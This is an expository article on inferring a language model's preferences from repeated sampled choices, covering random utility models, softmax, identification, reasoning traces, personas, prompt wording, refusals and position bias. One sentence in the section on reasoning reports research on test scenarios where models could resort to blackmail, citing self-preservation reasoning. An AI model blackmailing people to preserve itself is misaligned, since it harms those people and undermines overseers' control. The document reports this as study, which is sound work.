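# Inferring a language model's preferences from sampled choices

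## Choice frequencies, orderings and random utility

A language model may give different answers to the same question, so researchers ask each question many times and infer the model's preferences from the counts. Suppose an evaluator describes two outcomes to a model and asks it twenty times which one it prefers. The model picks the first outcome fourteen times and the second six times.

The weakest conclusion is a forecast that the model, if asked again, will pick the first outcome with a probability of about 0.7. Even this is uncertain with only twenty answers, since a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.85, which barely includes an even split. Most evaluators also want to say whether the model prefers the first outcome, how strongly, or how it would choose if a third outcome were added.

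Quite different accounts fit the same fourteen answers. The model may rank the first outcome higher, but an error reverses its answer three times in ten. It may have several rankings, most of which favour the first outcome, and use one of them each time. Or it may have no preference between the outcomes and tend to pick whichever option comes first in the prompt.

The difference matters once people hand decisions to a model. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that nobody who delegates a task can spell out their wishes for every case. The model's default preference decides the cases that the instructions don't cover, and models already negotiate for people and advise households on saving. An unstable default can cost money. An agent that picks a over b, b over c and c over a will pay a small fee for each swap and end up with what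 it started with. Economists call this a money pump.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) stress in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a user gets only one sampled answer. If the model splits 70 to 30, three in ten users get the minority answer and have no way of knowing it. Those answers may have nothing else in common if garbling produced them. But if they came from a rival ranking, that ranking may also change the model's choices on other questions, and whoever deploys the model would want to know which options it ranks highest.

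### Terms and formula

An *alternative* is one of the things being compared, such as an outcome, a product or a policy. A *menu* is the set of alternatives offered in one question, and a *pairwise menu* has two. A *forced choice* is a question that allows only the listed answers, with no "neither" or "equal". In a typical example from Buchanan and Foster, the choice is between a portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% and one with 12% and 20%, and the instruction is to reply with A or B only. This format makes choices easy to count, but a model with no preference still has to pick something, and a single such pick looks exactly like a preference.

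The *choice probability* is the chance that the model picks a given alternative from a given menu. The evaluator estimates it from a *choice frequency*, such as 14 out of 20, because asking the model questions doesn't reveal the probability directly.

An *ordering* is a complete ranking of the alternatives without ties, written here as a string, so that abc puts a first and c last. There are n! orderings of n alternatives, which is 6 for three alternatives, 5,040 for seven, and more than six quadrillion for eighteen.

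The *random utility model* is a hypothesis about how orderings produce choices. One fixed probability distribution covers all the orderings. For each question the chooser draws an ordering from it and picks whichever available alternative that ordering ranks highest. The evaluator sees the picks and never the draws, so the distribution over orderings goes by the name *latent distribution*. Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, writes the weight of an ordering π as ν(π) and the probability of picking x from menu A as

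$$P_A(x) = \sum_{\pi} \nu(\pi)\,\mathbf{1}\{\pi \text{ ranks } x \text{ above everything else in } A\}$$

The symbol **1** equals one when the condition in braces holds and zero otherwise, so the formula sums the weights of all orderings that rank x above the rest of the menu. The "utility" in the name comes from an equivalent description, in which the chooser draws a numerical score for each alternative and picks the one with the highest score. Sorting the scores gives an ordering, and the predicted choices depend only on that ordering.

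"Fixed" means that the same latent distribution must apply to every menu. If an evaluator could assume a different distribution for each menu, any set of frequencies would fit, and the hypothesis would be untestable.

Here is a made-up latent distribution over the orderings of a, b and c:

| Ordering | Weight |
|---|---|
| abc | 0.30 |
| acb | 0.10 |
| bac | 0.05 |
| bca | 0.20 |
| cab | 0.30 |
| cba | 0.05 |

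Three orderings put a above b, namely abc, acb and cab. The other two pairs work the same way:

- a over b: 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.70
- b over c: 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.55
- a over c: 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.45

With a probability of 0.70, fourteen picks out of twenty would be unsurprising. The chooser usually picks a over b and b over c, yet picks c over a 55% of the time. These majority choices form a cycle even though every ordering in the table is consistent. Voting theorists have long known that voters with consistent individual rankings can produce a cycle in an election. A cycle in a model's majority choices therefore doesn't rule out that orderings play a part in them.

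### One chooser or a population

The idea started with the psychologist Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), which turns the proportions of one person's repeated judgments into distances on a scale. The observer compares two weights, or two specimens of handwriting, and is not allowed to call them equal. The impression each specimen makes varies from one occasion to the next, and the observer picks the one that makes the stronger impression at that moment. Thurstone could extend the law to a group of people who each judge a pair once, but only by assuming that impressions across the group also follow a bell curve. He thought this safe unless the group was "split in some curious way" by its prejudices. A latent distribution over orderings can represent a split group by putting half its weight on one ranking and half on the reverse.

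Economists began studying random choice seriously in the 1950s. Lenfant (2018), in *Probabilising the consumer*, shows that they too had in mind a single shopper who hesitates, learns, or cannot tell two goods apart. Jacob Marschak was one of these economists, and the version of the theory built on orderings goes back to Block and Marschak (1959), *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, a working paper published in 1960.

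The shift to populations came with Daniel McFadden, who in the 1970s developed a random utility model that researchers could readily estimate from data on real consumers. Earlier applied work usually treated a market as one representative agent, as McFadden recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices* (2000), whereas his model lets consumers differ. In an interview with the bank UBS, he explained the random part using red cars, which some people get a lot out of owning and others do not. He said that a description of that spread of tastes is enough to predict how the population will behave. Each consumer can have stable preferences in this model, because the randomness comes from which consumer is sampled.

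Much of the theory that evaluators now borrow was developed for this second picture. Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011), in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices*, define the weight of an ordering as the fraction of consumers who hold it. In a choice between GM, Ford and Chrysler, Ford's market share is the share of people who rank them Ford, GM, Chrysler plus the share who rank them Ford, Chrysler, GM. On this *population reading*, the 0.05 on cba in the table above means that one person in twenty holds that ordering, and a researcher could in principle find those people and ask them how they rank the options.

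On the *single-chooser reading*, 0.05 is instead how often a single chooser draws cba. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026), a paper on testing theories of choice under risk, distinguishes the two readings as "preference heterogeneity" and "random preferences". The formula is the same for both, so it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

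A language model under repeated questioning appears to be a single chooser. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, treat it as one. They contrast a chooser that has one order and sometimes errs with a chooser that has several orders and draws on a different one from judgment to judgment. Chawla and colleagues place the population inside the model. Language models learn from text by millions of authors and then from the feedback of many annotators, so a model may carry many perspectives at once, a "parliament of thoughts". That is a reasonable guess about where several orderings might come from, but it doesn't mean that any of them belongs to a person the evaluator could find. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the model behaves *as if* its choices came from orderings.

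### Fit, uniqueness and mechanism

An evaluator who infers preferences from choice frequencies can confuse three questions: whether any latent distribution fits the choice probabilities, whether only one does, and whether a distribution that fits describes anything inside the model.

Some choice probabilities cannot come from any latent distribution over orderings. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, a chooser always picks a over b, always picks b over c, and picks a over c half the time. Every ordering this chooser draws must put a above b and b above c, and therefore a above c, so the chooser would have to pick a over c every time. Choice probabilities satisfy *stochastic rationality* if at least one latent distribution could have produced them. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, had GPT-6 Luna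 and DeepSeek V4 Flash choose among Apple Watches and rejected stochastic rationality for both models. They note that people who use models as shopping agents or as stand-ins for survey respondents often assume that the answers come from strict preferences.

Chawla and colleagues also reject what they call random utility models, for nearly every language model and task they tried, but they use the term for a narrower family than Chang and colleagues do. In that family, each alternative has one fixed score, independent noise of the same kind is added to every score, and the alternative with the higher total is chosen. Such a model can never produce the circle of majorities computed above, whereas a mixture of orderings can. Chawla and colleagues replace it with a mixture of several score lists, which is still a random utility model in the broad sense that Chang and colleagues test. The rejection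 by Chang and colleagues is therefore much stronger, because it applies to the broader family.

If a latent distribution fits the choice probabilities, others may fit them too. The three probabilities in the worked example, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.45, also follow from weights of 0.45 on abc, 0.10 on bca, 0.25 on cab, 0.20 on cba, and zero on acb and bac. The orderings with a above b carry 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70, those with b above c carry 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55, and abc alone supplies the 0.45 for a over c. All three probabilities match, although two of the six orderings have lost all their weight and the weight on cba has risen from 0.05 to 0.20.

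This is a failure of *identification*. Sher and colleagues call a latent distribution *identified* when every other distribution would give a different choice probability for at least one alternative in at least one available menu. The definition refers to the probabilities themselves, regardless of how well anyone has estimated them.

Sampling error is a separate problem, and more samples reduce it. Fourteen picks out of twenty leave the choice probability somewhere between 0.48 and 0.85, while 1,400 picks out of 2,000 narrow that range to between 0.68 and 0.72. But more samples don't help to distinguish the two sets of weights. An evaluator who knew all three pairwise probabilities exactly would still not know whether cba has a weight of 0.05 or 0.20. The weight of cba could be anything from 0 to 0.20, and that of abc anything from 0.25 to 0.45. Weights that the choice probabilities confine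 to a range in this way are *partially identified*.

Even when repeating the same questions can't distinguish the two sets of weights, offering all three alternatives at once can. The chooser then picks a with probability 0.40 under the weights in the table and 0.45 under the rival weights. Turansick recounts that with three alternatives, the choice probabilities from every possible menu determine the latent distribution. With four or more, they generally do not, and a well-known example by Peter Fishburn has two distributions that give the same choice probabilities on every menu but have no orderings in common.

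A latent distribution may fit the choices well, and even be the only one that fits, without describing anything inside the model. For example, a program could store three weighted coins, one for each pair of options. When someone asks about a and b, it flips the first coin, which comes up a 70% of the time. The other two have weights of 0.55 and 0.45. This program contains no ordering, yet on pairwise questions it gives the same choice probabilities as a program that draws from the six orderings in the table. No number of such questions, each asked afresh, can distinguish the two programs. Wasson and colleagues make the corresponding point about morality, that a model whose choices fit an ordering of moral wrongs may have made them by a process with no moral content.

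## Where the randomness in a model's answers comes from

When a language model answers with a single letter and does no reasoning first, chance enters at only one step. The model reads the whole prompt and computes a score, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character, and the answer "A" is one token. A formula known as *softmax* turns the logits into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random in line with them. If u_i is the logit of token i, Buchanan and Foster give its probability as

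$$P(i)=\frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

Here τ is the *temperature*, a setting that divides every logit before the draw. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. If A and B have nearly all the probability and the model picks A 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, A's logit is about 0.85 higher than B's. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the effective gap and raises A's share to 84%. A temperature of 2 halves the gap and lowers A's share to 60%. As the temperature approaches zero, A's share approaches 100%.

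For a given prompt, the calculation before the draw is the same in every call. In their study of moral choices, Wasson and colleagues stopped just before the draw and read the probabilities directly. They note that an identical prompt returns identical values on every trial. So an evaluator who collects twenty immediate answers to one prompt has sampled twenty times from the same distribution. If the model has several rankings of the options, it isn't using a different one in each call, because that would change the logits.

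### Softmax as a random utility model

Drawing a token from a list of probabilities doesn't look much like drawing an ordering and picking its top option. But Buchanan and Foster prove that the softmax draw gives exactly the same probabilities as a different procedure, which adds independent random noise to every logit and picks the token with the highest total:

$$U_i = u_i + \tau\,\varepsilon_i$$

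The noise ε_i follows the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the chance of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)). McFadden applied this model to consumers in the 1970s. Economists have to estimate a consumer's scores from choices, but anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can read its logits directly.

The proof takes a few lines. Token i wins if every rival j has noise below ε_i + (u_i − u_j)/τ. Hold ε_i fixed for the moment and write t for e^(−ε_i). By the Gumbel formula, rival j falls short with probability exp(−t·e^((u_j−u_i)/τ)). The noise terms are independent, so the chance that all the rivals fall short is the product of these probabilities, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. Now let ε_i vary again. The variable t then ranges over the positive numbers with density e^(−t), and averaging over it gives

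$$P(i)=\int_0^\infty e^{-t}\exp\Big(-t\sum_{j\neq i}e^{(u_j-u_i)/\tau}\Big)\,dt=\frac{1}{\sum_j e^{(u_j-u_i)/\tau}}$$

The sum on the right includes i itself, whose term equals one. Multiplying top and bottom by e^(u_i/τ) gives softmax.

Every one-token answer therefore fits a random utility model, but within a single prompt the fit is uninformative. Any positive probabilities for A and B would fit, since their logarithms can serve as the logits, so a model that answered at random or by the shape of the letters would fit too.

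The hypothesis makes a testable claim only about choices across different prompts, and the proof doesn't cover those. Logits depend on the whole prompt. Comparing a with b, b with c, and a with c takes three prompts, and the architecture doesn't force a to have the same logit when the alternative is b as when it is c. Buchanan and Foster say that the ranking within one prompt is transitive by construction, but that whether rankings from separate prompts agree is an empirical question.

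They used investment portfolios to test whether the scores were fixed. If they were, adding a third portfolio that is clearly worse than the other two would not change the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. Their index for this equals 1 when the odds don't change, and its average ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for the smaller Llama 3.1. In a single comparison, an index of 0.12 means that the odds were multiplied or divided by about fifteen. The models' rankings were much more consistent. When a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, it also preferred the first to the third at least 86% of the time, and most models came close to 100%.

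### Fixed scores that look like a mixture

Suppose the logits for a, b and c agree across prompts, and that dividing them by the temperature and then exponentiating gives values in the ratio 4:2:1. The model then picks a over b with probability 4/(4+2), or 2/3, b over c with probability 2/3, and a over c with probability 4/5. If offered all three, it picks a, b and c with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

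The Gumbel description also gives a probability for each complete ordering of a, b and c by their noisy totals. The chance that a comes first is 4/7. If it does, the odds that b rather than c comes second are still 2:1. This can be shown by converting each total U into a finishing time e^(−U/τ), so that the highest total finishes first. These times follow exponential distributions, which are memoryless. Once a has finished, the time already elapsed doesn't affect whether b or c finishes next.

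| Ordering | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| abc | 4/7 × 2/3 | 8/21 ≈ 0.381 |
| acb | 4/7 × 1/3 | 4/21 ≈ 0.190 |
| bac | 2/7 × 4/5 | 8/35 ≈ 0.229 |
| bca | 2/7 × 1/5 | 2/35 ≈ 0.057 |
| cab | 1/7 × 2/3 | 2/21 ≈ 0.095 |
| cba | 1/7 × 1/3 | 1/21 ≈ 0.048 |

The probabilities of the orderings that rank a above b sum to 14/21, which equals the 2/3 given earlier. The other choice probabilities also match when calculated this way.

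This model has only three fixed numbers, and no ordering of the options persists from one call to the next. An evaluator who fitted a mixture of orderings to it could still report that it ranks them abc 38% of the time and cba 5% of the time. But there may be no ordering even within a call, because the software can sample without adding Gumbel noise. It can instead generate one random number between 0 and 1 and pick the option whose share of that interval contains the number. If the number falls in a's share, the software picks a without ranking b against c.

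### Competing readings of the same split

Researchers disagree about what is varying when a model splits its answers. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, treat the variation as sampling noise around fixed scores. They gave models 240 pairs of hotel rooms that differed in price, view, floor and other features, had them choose a room from each pair on a user's behalf, and estimated how much extra each model would pay for each feature. They considered a *mixed logit*, which lets the weights on the features differ between choosers, but rejected it because all the answers came from a single model in a single configuration.

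But they ran their main experiments at a temperature of 0, which is meant to remove sampling noise. For those runs, they describe the random term as unobserved variation across the 240 dilemmas. The term then measures how far the choices depart from a weighted sum of the listed features, not how often the model would change its answer if asked again. They also ran the experiment ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and the estimates from temperature 0 were broadly representative of these runs. This is mildly reassuring, though a mixture of several sets of weights could also have a stable average. The argument against the mixed logit also depends on one model having one set of weights, which Chawla and colleagues deny when they describe a model as a parliament of thoughts.

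Wasson and colleagues give exact tests for whether answers come from one ordering applied with error or from several orderings sampled in turn. For a single ordering, the lenient test requires at least half the answers to every pair to agree with it, and the strict test requires nine in ten. For several orderings, the choice probabilities must fit some mixture of orderings, which they call the general random utility model. The choice probabilities from the 4:2:1 scores pass the lenient test with the ordering abc, fail the strict one, and fit the mixture in the table. The same frequencies can therefore be explained by fixed scores plus noise, a single ordering with frequent errors, or a mixture of six orderings.

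They also suggest that a model serving many users perhaps ought to accommodate a range of permissible moral views, which a mixture of orderings could do. But they describe the chooser in this reading as sampling an ordering depending on "mental state or decision context". They tested models with reasoning switched off, so neither the state nor the context differs between calls with the same prompt. This leaves little basis for the reading as an account of what happens inside the model, although the probabilities may still have the right form.

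Near-indifference is a simpler explanation for many splits. Buchanan and Foster measured the gap in log-odds between two portfolios after correcting for their position in the prompt. The gap averaged 6.1, or odds of about 450 to 1, when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It averaged 1.8, or about 6 to 1, when the two had equal utility under their fitted utility function. Splits with a large minority should therefore occur mostly when the options are close in value.

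An even split doesn't necessarily mean that a model is indifferent, because putting half the weight on one strong ranking and half on its reverse also produces one. An indifferent model also may not split its answers evenly. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had models play matching pennies, including a version in which the two actions differed only in their labels and their order in the list. After reasoning, Gemma 4 picked the first action listed in all 1,440 of its replies as one of the players. Its choices split evenly overall only because Foster had swapped the order in half the prompts.

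### Whether models can randomise on purpose

People sometimes choose to leave a decision to chance. Foster cites an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva in which subjects chose between lotteries and could pay a little to have a simulated coin flip decide for them, and 29% of them did so at some point. Such people want the mix, so their random choices require neither an error nor several rankings. A model could in principle do the same in a single token. To pick A over B a quarter of the time at a temperature of 1, it would need to give A a logit about 1.1 below B's.

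Models are bad at choosing randomly with stated probabilities. Foster told six of them to pick one letter with a given probability and another letter otherwise, using nine probabilities from 1% to 99%. When told to pick each letter half the time and answer immediately, Qwen3.8 chose the letter named first in the instruction 67% of the time, Gemma 4 75% and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 81%. When the probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 picked the letter with the higher stated probability in all 23,040 immediate answers across the temperatures tested.

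Models were worse at randomizing when they reasoned first. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always picked the more likely letter, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. In the matching pennies game, Gemma 4 often worked out the correct mix of actions but then reasoned its way to a single one. In one reply, it wrote that it would be flipping a coin and continued, "But since I have to pick one".

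When Foster showed the models a record of their earlier choices, most of them began to alternate. Gemma 4 chose each letter exactly five times in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences with equal probabilities, while independent coin flips would split evenly in only about twelve. Access to a random number generator reduced every model's average error across the nine probabilities from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less.

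Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found a similar failure when the options had no relevant differences. They told seven models to choose at random and asked each question fifty times, with reasoning off and a temperature of 1. Their randomness index is 1 for a perfectly even spread of answers and 0 for the same answer every time. On English text questions, scores ranged from 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.78 for Kimi K2.5. Kimi's score fell to 0.18 when the questions were in Chinese.

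A model without tools is thus unlikely to produce a steady 70–30 split by deliberately randomising. An evaluator also can't avoid repeated sampling by telling a model to answer in proportion to how much it likes each option. An agent that can run code could use a random number generator, but it may not do so. In the game, Gemma 4 called the generator in only 7% of decisions once the payoffs were unequal.

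### When a model reasons first

Most of the analysis so far assumed an immediate answer. A reasoning model first writes a text, often a long one, by drawing hundreds or thousands of tokens, and then answers in light of it. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) describes such a model as a probability distribution over reasoning texts followed by answers. The chance of answer y to question Q is then an average over all the texts c that the model might write:

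$$P(y\mid Q)=\sum_c P(c\mid Q)\,P(y\mid Q,c)$$

Suppose seven in ten of a model's reasoning texts lead almost surely to A and the other three lead almost surely to B. The model picks A about 70% of the time, as would a model whose logits favour A by 0.85 in every call. But in the first model, nearly all the randomness comes from sampling the reasoning text rather than the final answer.

When a model reasons before answering, even a single model in a single configuration can have choice probabilities in the form of a mixed logit. Each reasoning text produces its own logits for A and B, so the overall probability is an average of softmax probabilities computed from different scores. The texts might even correspond to orderings, with one line of reasoning putting price first and another comfort. But the random utility model requires the same latent distribution for every menu, and the probability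 of each reasoning text, P(c | Q), depends on the question. If a menu with a cheap option prompts more reasoning about price, the choice frequencies across menus may not fit any mixture of orderings, even if each text follows a consistent one.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that studying a single reasoning text is misleading, and resamples the text from chosen points to see how the outcomes change. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) sampled five reasoning texts per prompt and five answers per text, and found that holding the text fixed substantially reduced the variation in whether a model refused or complied. For moral dilemmas, *MoReBench* (2025) replaced the model's own reasoning with someone else's. Reasoning against the model's usual choice changed its choice in 81% to 92% of cases, compared with 1% to 9% for expert-written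 reasoning that agreed with it.

A model's stated reasons may not be a reliable guide to the preferences behind its answer. In test scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail, Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation had little causal effect on whether it did. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) also cites earlier findings that reasoning models decide early and that the remaining text has little influence on the decision. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) measures this by cutting a text off partway, letting the model finish it many times, and counting how often it reaches the original answer. Some models were committed to wrong answers very early on, so the random draws that decided those answers were in the opening sentences.

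Models that reason before answering often give the same answer in every sample. When Gemma 4 played one side of a matching pennies game with unequal payoffs, Foster found that it gave the same answer in all 40 replies for 65 of 72 versions of the prompt. When Buchanan and Foster had four small models explain themselves before choosing a portfolio, all four chose more deterministically, though Gemma 2 only slightly. Estimated risk aversion also changed, falling by almost half for the smaller Llama 3.1 and rising by about a quarter for Gemma 2. So researchers can't use the frequencies of a model's immediate answers in place of the frequencies of its answers after reasoning.

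Agreement between sampled answers to the same prompt also doesn't imply a settled view. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models' verdicts on moral dilemmas still depended substantially on details such as where the instructions appeared. One of these models, QwQ-32B, repeatedly wrote "but wait" and went back over the alternatives without reaching consistent conclusions.

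Setting the temperature to 0 also doesn't make longer reasoning repeatable in practice. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) reran reasoning methods on the same problems and found that scores still varied from run to run when the model always took the most likely token. In methods that search through candidate lines of reasoning, part of the variation came from errors in rating the candidates. An evaluator who asks once at temperature 0 may therefore still be seeing one draw from a distribution.

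### Personas across fresh samples

If a model contains many perspectives, it might answer from different ones in different samples. Most of the available evidence is about personas that come from a prompt or extra training, and these are fairly steady. *Stable Personas* (2026) assigned models personas with different levels of ADHD symptoms and ran each fifty times. The persona accounted for 92% of the variance in the models' questionnaire scores, and prompt wording for less than 1%. *More Than Just Style* (2026) trained personality preferences into models and then prompted them to act out the opposite personality. The trained preference persisted in 74% of 138 comparisons and reversed in the rest.

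Preferences can differ widely between personas. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a "slacker" persona's favourite tasks included a true-or-false question about whether sharks are mammals, while a "contrarian" liked writing fantasy fiction and disliked giving tips on staying organised. Reusens and colleagues estimated that Gemini 3.1 Pro would pay HK$849 a night for access to the hotel club when the prompt gave no information about the user, and HK$92,562 when it described a business traveller whose company was paying for everything. No room in the experiment cost more than HK$3,200, so price had almost no effect on the choice made for the business traveller.

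A model without an assigned persona could therefore produce very mixed frequencies if it slipped into different personas on different calls. This can't happen when it answers a fixed prompt immediately, because every call starts from the same logits. A reasoning model could slip, though, because the first few sentences it samples can set the point of view for the rest. The experiments in which assigned personas were steady don't rule this out, because the prompt or the training had already chosen the persona.

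## Asking the questions and recording the answers

A model's choice probabilities depend on the whole prompt, including parts unrelated to the two alternatives. The evaluator has to decide how to phrase the question, label the options, order them and count refusals, and each of these decisions can change the recorded choice frequencies.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical template. It contains, in order, a statement that the two options describe states of the world, a question about which one the model would prefer, the options labeled Option A and Option B, and an instruction to respond with only "A" or "B". The options are short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot".

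### Wording, labels and order

Using a single wording keeps the comparisons uniform, but the results may hold only for that wording. Chawla and colleagues wrote four versions of each question, using two phrasings, each with and without a role for the model. For example, when asking which of two jokes was funnier, they told the model in half the versions that it was a comedian. This let them check that their main result, intransitive choices, also appeared within each wording.

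The evidence on how much wording matters is mixed. Buchanan and Foster presented the same pairs of portfolios using their usual prompt, a neutral paraphrase and a compact table. With all three, every model favoured higher returns and lower risk. But the smaller Llama 3.1's estimated risk aversion fell from 0.0091 with the usual prompt to 0.0058 with the paraphrase and 0.0002 with the table, which is close to indifference to risk. Gemma 4's estimate stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050.

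Mazeika and colleagues found more stability in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The average scores they fitted to the outcomes correlated strongly across seven languages, several phrasings of the question, and prompts with typos or odd spacing. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the outcomes ranged from getting a parrot to saving a child from a terminal illness. A change of wording is unlikely to reverse a choice between outcomes that different, but it can more easily reverse one between two similar portfolios.

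The answer format can also change a model's answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 survey questions and varied whether the options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model replied with a number or the full text. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation of countries' average answers.

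Labels should be single tokens if the evaluator wants to read the choice from one token. They should also carry no meaning, though a model may still favour one of them. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes a dispute over whether models favour a particular letter or a particular place in the list. The usual template always lists A first, so swapping the two options changes both the letter and the position of each. Asking in both orders therefore balances out either bias, but to tell them apart, the evaluator also needs prompts that list B first. Chawla and colleagues drew random letters as labels so that a bias toward "A" would not affect every pair in the same way.

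Asking every pair in both orders doubles the number of questions, but the alternatives are worse. According to *GYROval*, telling a model that the order is random doesn't remove the order bias, and neither does asking it to reason step by step. Buchanan and Foster found that having the model explain its choice first increased the bias in all four models they tested. In the smaller Llama 3.1, the average advantage of the first position rose from 0.17 to 2.6 in log-odds. For two otherwise equal options, that raises the odds of choosing the first from 1.2:1 to about 14:1.

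### Sessions and sampling settings

Each question needs a fresh session. Earlier answers left in the conversation become part of the next prompt and can influence the next choice. For example, most of Foster's models began to alternate.

Buchanan and Foster set the temperature to 1, which leaves the logits unchanged. A temperature of 0 would hide the difference between a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split. Temperature matters less if the evaluator only wants a ranking. Mazeika and colleagues found that the average scores fitted at different temperatures correlated above 0.99.

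Another setting, *top-p*, limits sampling to the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability reaches p. Suppose p is 0.9 and the model gives A a probability of 0.93. A alone reaches the threshold, so the software never draws B, and the evaluator records 100% instead of 93%. Setting top-p to 1 avoids this. Chawla and colleagues kept each model's default temperature, which is closer to what users get but makes frequencies harder to compare between models.

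If the developer exposes token probabilities, the evaluator can read them instead of sampling. Wasson and colleagues took the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" and divided each by their sum. This is safe when the two labels have nearly all the probability, and in the five models they tested, the labels had at least 98% on average. But in Buchanan and Foster's test, the larger Llama 3.1 put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens. Some of these could be formatting marks that come just before an answer, and the answers that follow them might be split differently between "1" and "2".

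First-token probabilities can also be used in fewer cases. Wasson and colleagues had to leave out Anthropic's Claude because they couldn't access its token probabilities. The method applies only to immediate answers, and they acknowledge that treating a first-token probability as a preference is an assumption.

### Refusals and invalid answers

Most evaluators discard answers that don't name one of the options. Suppose a model picks option a 60 times and option b 20 times in 100 attempts, and refuses the other 20 times. Option a's share is 75% if the evaluator discards the refusals, and 70% if each refusal counts as half a vote for each option. If the model had chosen an option every time, the share could have been anywhere from 60% to 80%. Reporting only the 75% hides this range, and the problem is worse if the model refuses more often on some pairs than on others.

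*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyses an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between a description written by a person and one written by a model. In three runs of about 500 attempts each, GPT-3.5 compared film summaries by GPT-4 with human ones. It gave 22, 94 and 142 invalid answers, and GPT-4's share of the valid answers was 54%, 66% and 70% respectively. The runs may have differed in other ways, but a reader who saw only the shares would not know that more than a quarter of the answers in the last run were invalid.

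Chawla and colleagues noticed that models sometimes refuse to choose or say they are picking at random. They discard answers that name neither option. To allow for random picks, their statistical model assumes that each choice is a fair coin flip with probability α and otherwise follows the model's scores. Forcing a choice can hide a great deal of neutrality. When the 24 models in *Mind the Gap* (2026) could answer "equal" or "depends", they did so on between 48% and 100% of questions about their stated preferences.

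### How many answers to collect

If the true choice probability is p and the evaluator collects n independent answers, the standard error of the frequency is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model picks an option half the time, the standard error of its estimated choice probability is about 0.11 with 20 answers and about 0.011 with 2,000, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many answers. The standard error formula is unreliable when all the answers agree. It gives zero for 20 identical answers, but a model that picks the other option 13% of the time would still produce such a run about one time in sixteen.

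The number of calls grows quickly with the number of alternatives. Fifty items make 1,225 pairs, and getting 20 answers for each pair in each combination of four wordings and two orders takes 196,000 calls. Mazeika and colleagues had 500 outcomes, or 124,750 pairs, and usually ran each prompt ten times. Covering every pair in both orders would have taken almost 2.5 million answers, so they used an algorithm to select the most informative pairs.

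Extra samples of one prompt reduce only the sampling error for that prompt. They don't show what the model would choose if the evaluator phrased the question differently. Suppose the choice probability averages one half over all reasonable wordings and varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.15. An evaluator who asks one wording 2,000 times will estimate the probability for that wording to within about 0.01, but will typically miss the average by 0.15. Asking ten wordings 20 times each requires a tenth as many answers and reduces the typical error to about 0.06.

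Żatuchin reaches a similar conclusion about experiments in which several models judge each other's texts. A design with five models and 200 trials per combination has a 66% chance of detecting a five-point preference for a model's own writing. Increasing the trials to 3,000 raises the chance only to 85%, because more trials don't reduce the variation between combinations. Using eight models with 200 trials gives an 86% chance.

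### Position effects and indifference

Position effects are still common. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of social intelligence, 12 of 15 models picked the first option between 45% and 58% of the time, and the other three leaned towards the second. An overall rate near 50% doesn't rule out position effects, because a model can favour the first option in some pairs and the second in others.

In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), the abstention rate measured with one fixed arrangement of the answers was off by only 0.2 percentage points, but moving the answers around made the model switch between abstaining and answering on 7.8% of the questions. A better measure of the effect of order is the share of pairs in which the model picks the same position in both orders. In the recorded runs that Żatuchin examined, this share ranged from 8% to 84%,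 with a median of 40%.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that position effects do not show a lack of preferences. When they offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. With $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car in both orders. They conclude that the model answers "A" to express indifference, because the prompt gives it no other way. On pairs without a confident choice, GPT-4o often favoured "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".

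They therefore average the answers to each pair over the two orders, so a model that always answers "A" is recorded as choosing each option half the time. Across many models, scores fitted to the averaged answers predicted held-out choices markedly better than scores fitted without averaging, which they take as strong evidence for their interpretation.

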